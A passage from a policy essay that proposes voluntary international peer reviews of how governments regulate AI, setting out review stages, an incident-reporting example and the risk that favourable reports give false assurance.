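| Evidence | The government assesses itself, and reviewers trace past incidents through its files and interview companies and independent researchers in private | Officials or companies refuse access on security grounds |
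| Exercise | Reviewers simulate an incident and time how long it takes to reach an official who can act | The government rehearses for the date |
| Corrections | The government has 60 days to fix faults and dispute facts | It uses the time to get criticism softened |
| Report | Participants question the government in private, and can adopt the report over its objection; the published text lists corrections made and evidence refused | The government withdraws before publication |
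| Follow-up | Reviewers return after one year and start a new review after two | They run out of staff, or close recommendations too early |

Tracing incidents would show whether a government applies its law, which reviewers cannot learn from the statute alone. Suppose the law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and reviewers find six incidents. Companies reported five on time, but the reviewers heard about the sixth from an independent researcher. The regulator asked for records in only one case and had no engineer who could interpret them.

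The reviewers should address each recommendation to whoever can carry it out. In this example the regulator needs engineers, so the recommendation should go to the finance ministry. The review still couldn't show that AI had become safer, because better reporting would raise the number of known incidents even if the true number fell.

### Voluntary review and false assurance

A compulsory review would probably lack the most important participants. The United States has twice stayed away from a UN human rights review, even though it was free to decline the recommendations. In the meantime, states that volunteered could work out usable standards, which would take only a few officials' time. They would also have specific proposals ready if an accident made politicians want to act, just as the OECD's reviewers had proposals ready when the UK finally rewrote its bribery law. GCSP argues that states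 almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that the regimes for civil aviation and nuclear safety both grew from narrow, practical steps.

Critics could reply that the most careful governments will volunteer and the others will stay away. A favourable report may also persuade ministers and voters that AI is under control, and a government could even cite it as a reason not to pass a stronger law. Foreign reviewers called Japan's nuclear regulator "effectively independent" less than four years before the Fukushima accident, in a much more mature field than AI. AI regulators rely on tests whose meaning experts still dispute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

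The danger of false assurance depends a good deal on what the reviewers claim. A finding that the regulator heard about five of six incidents on time is not an endorsement of anyone's AI models, but a certificate for the whole country might look like one. Governments that volunteer could therefore start without certificates or overall grades. They would then be under less pressure, since fear of a bad grade may be part of why Basel members corrected their rules so quickly. The first few reports would show whether reviews without grades are worthwhile. If no participating government publishes anything that embarrasses it, outsiders will have little reason to believe any praise in the reports.
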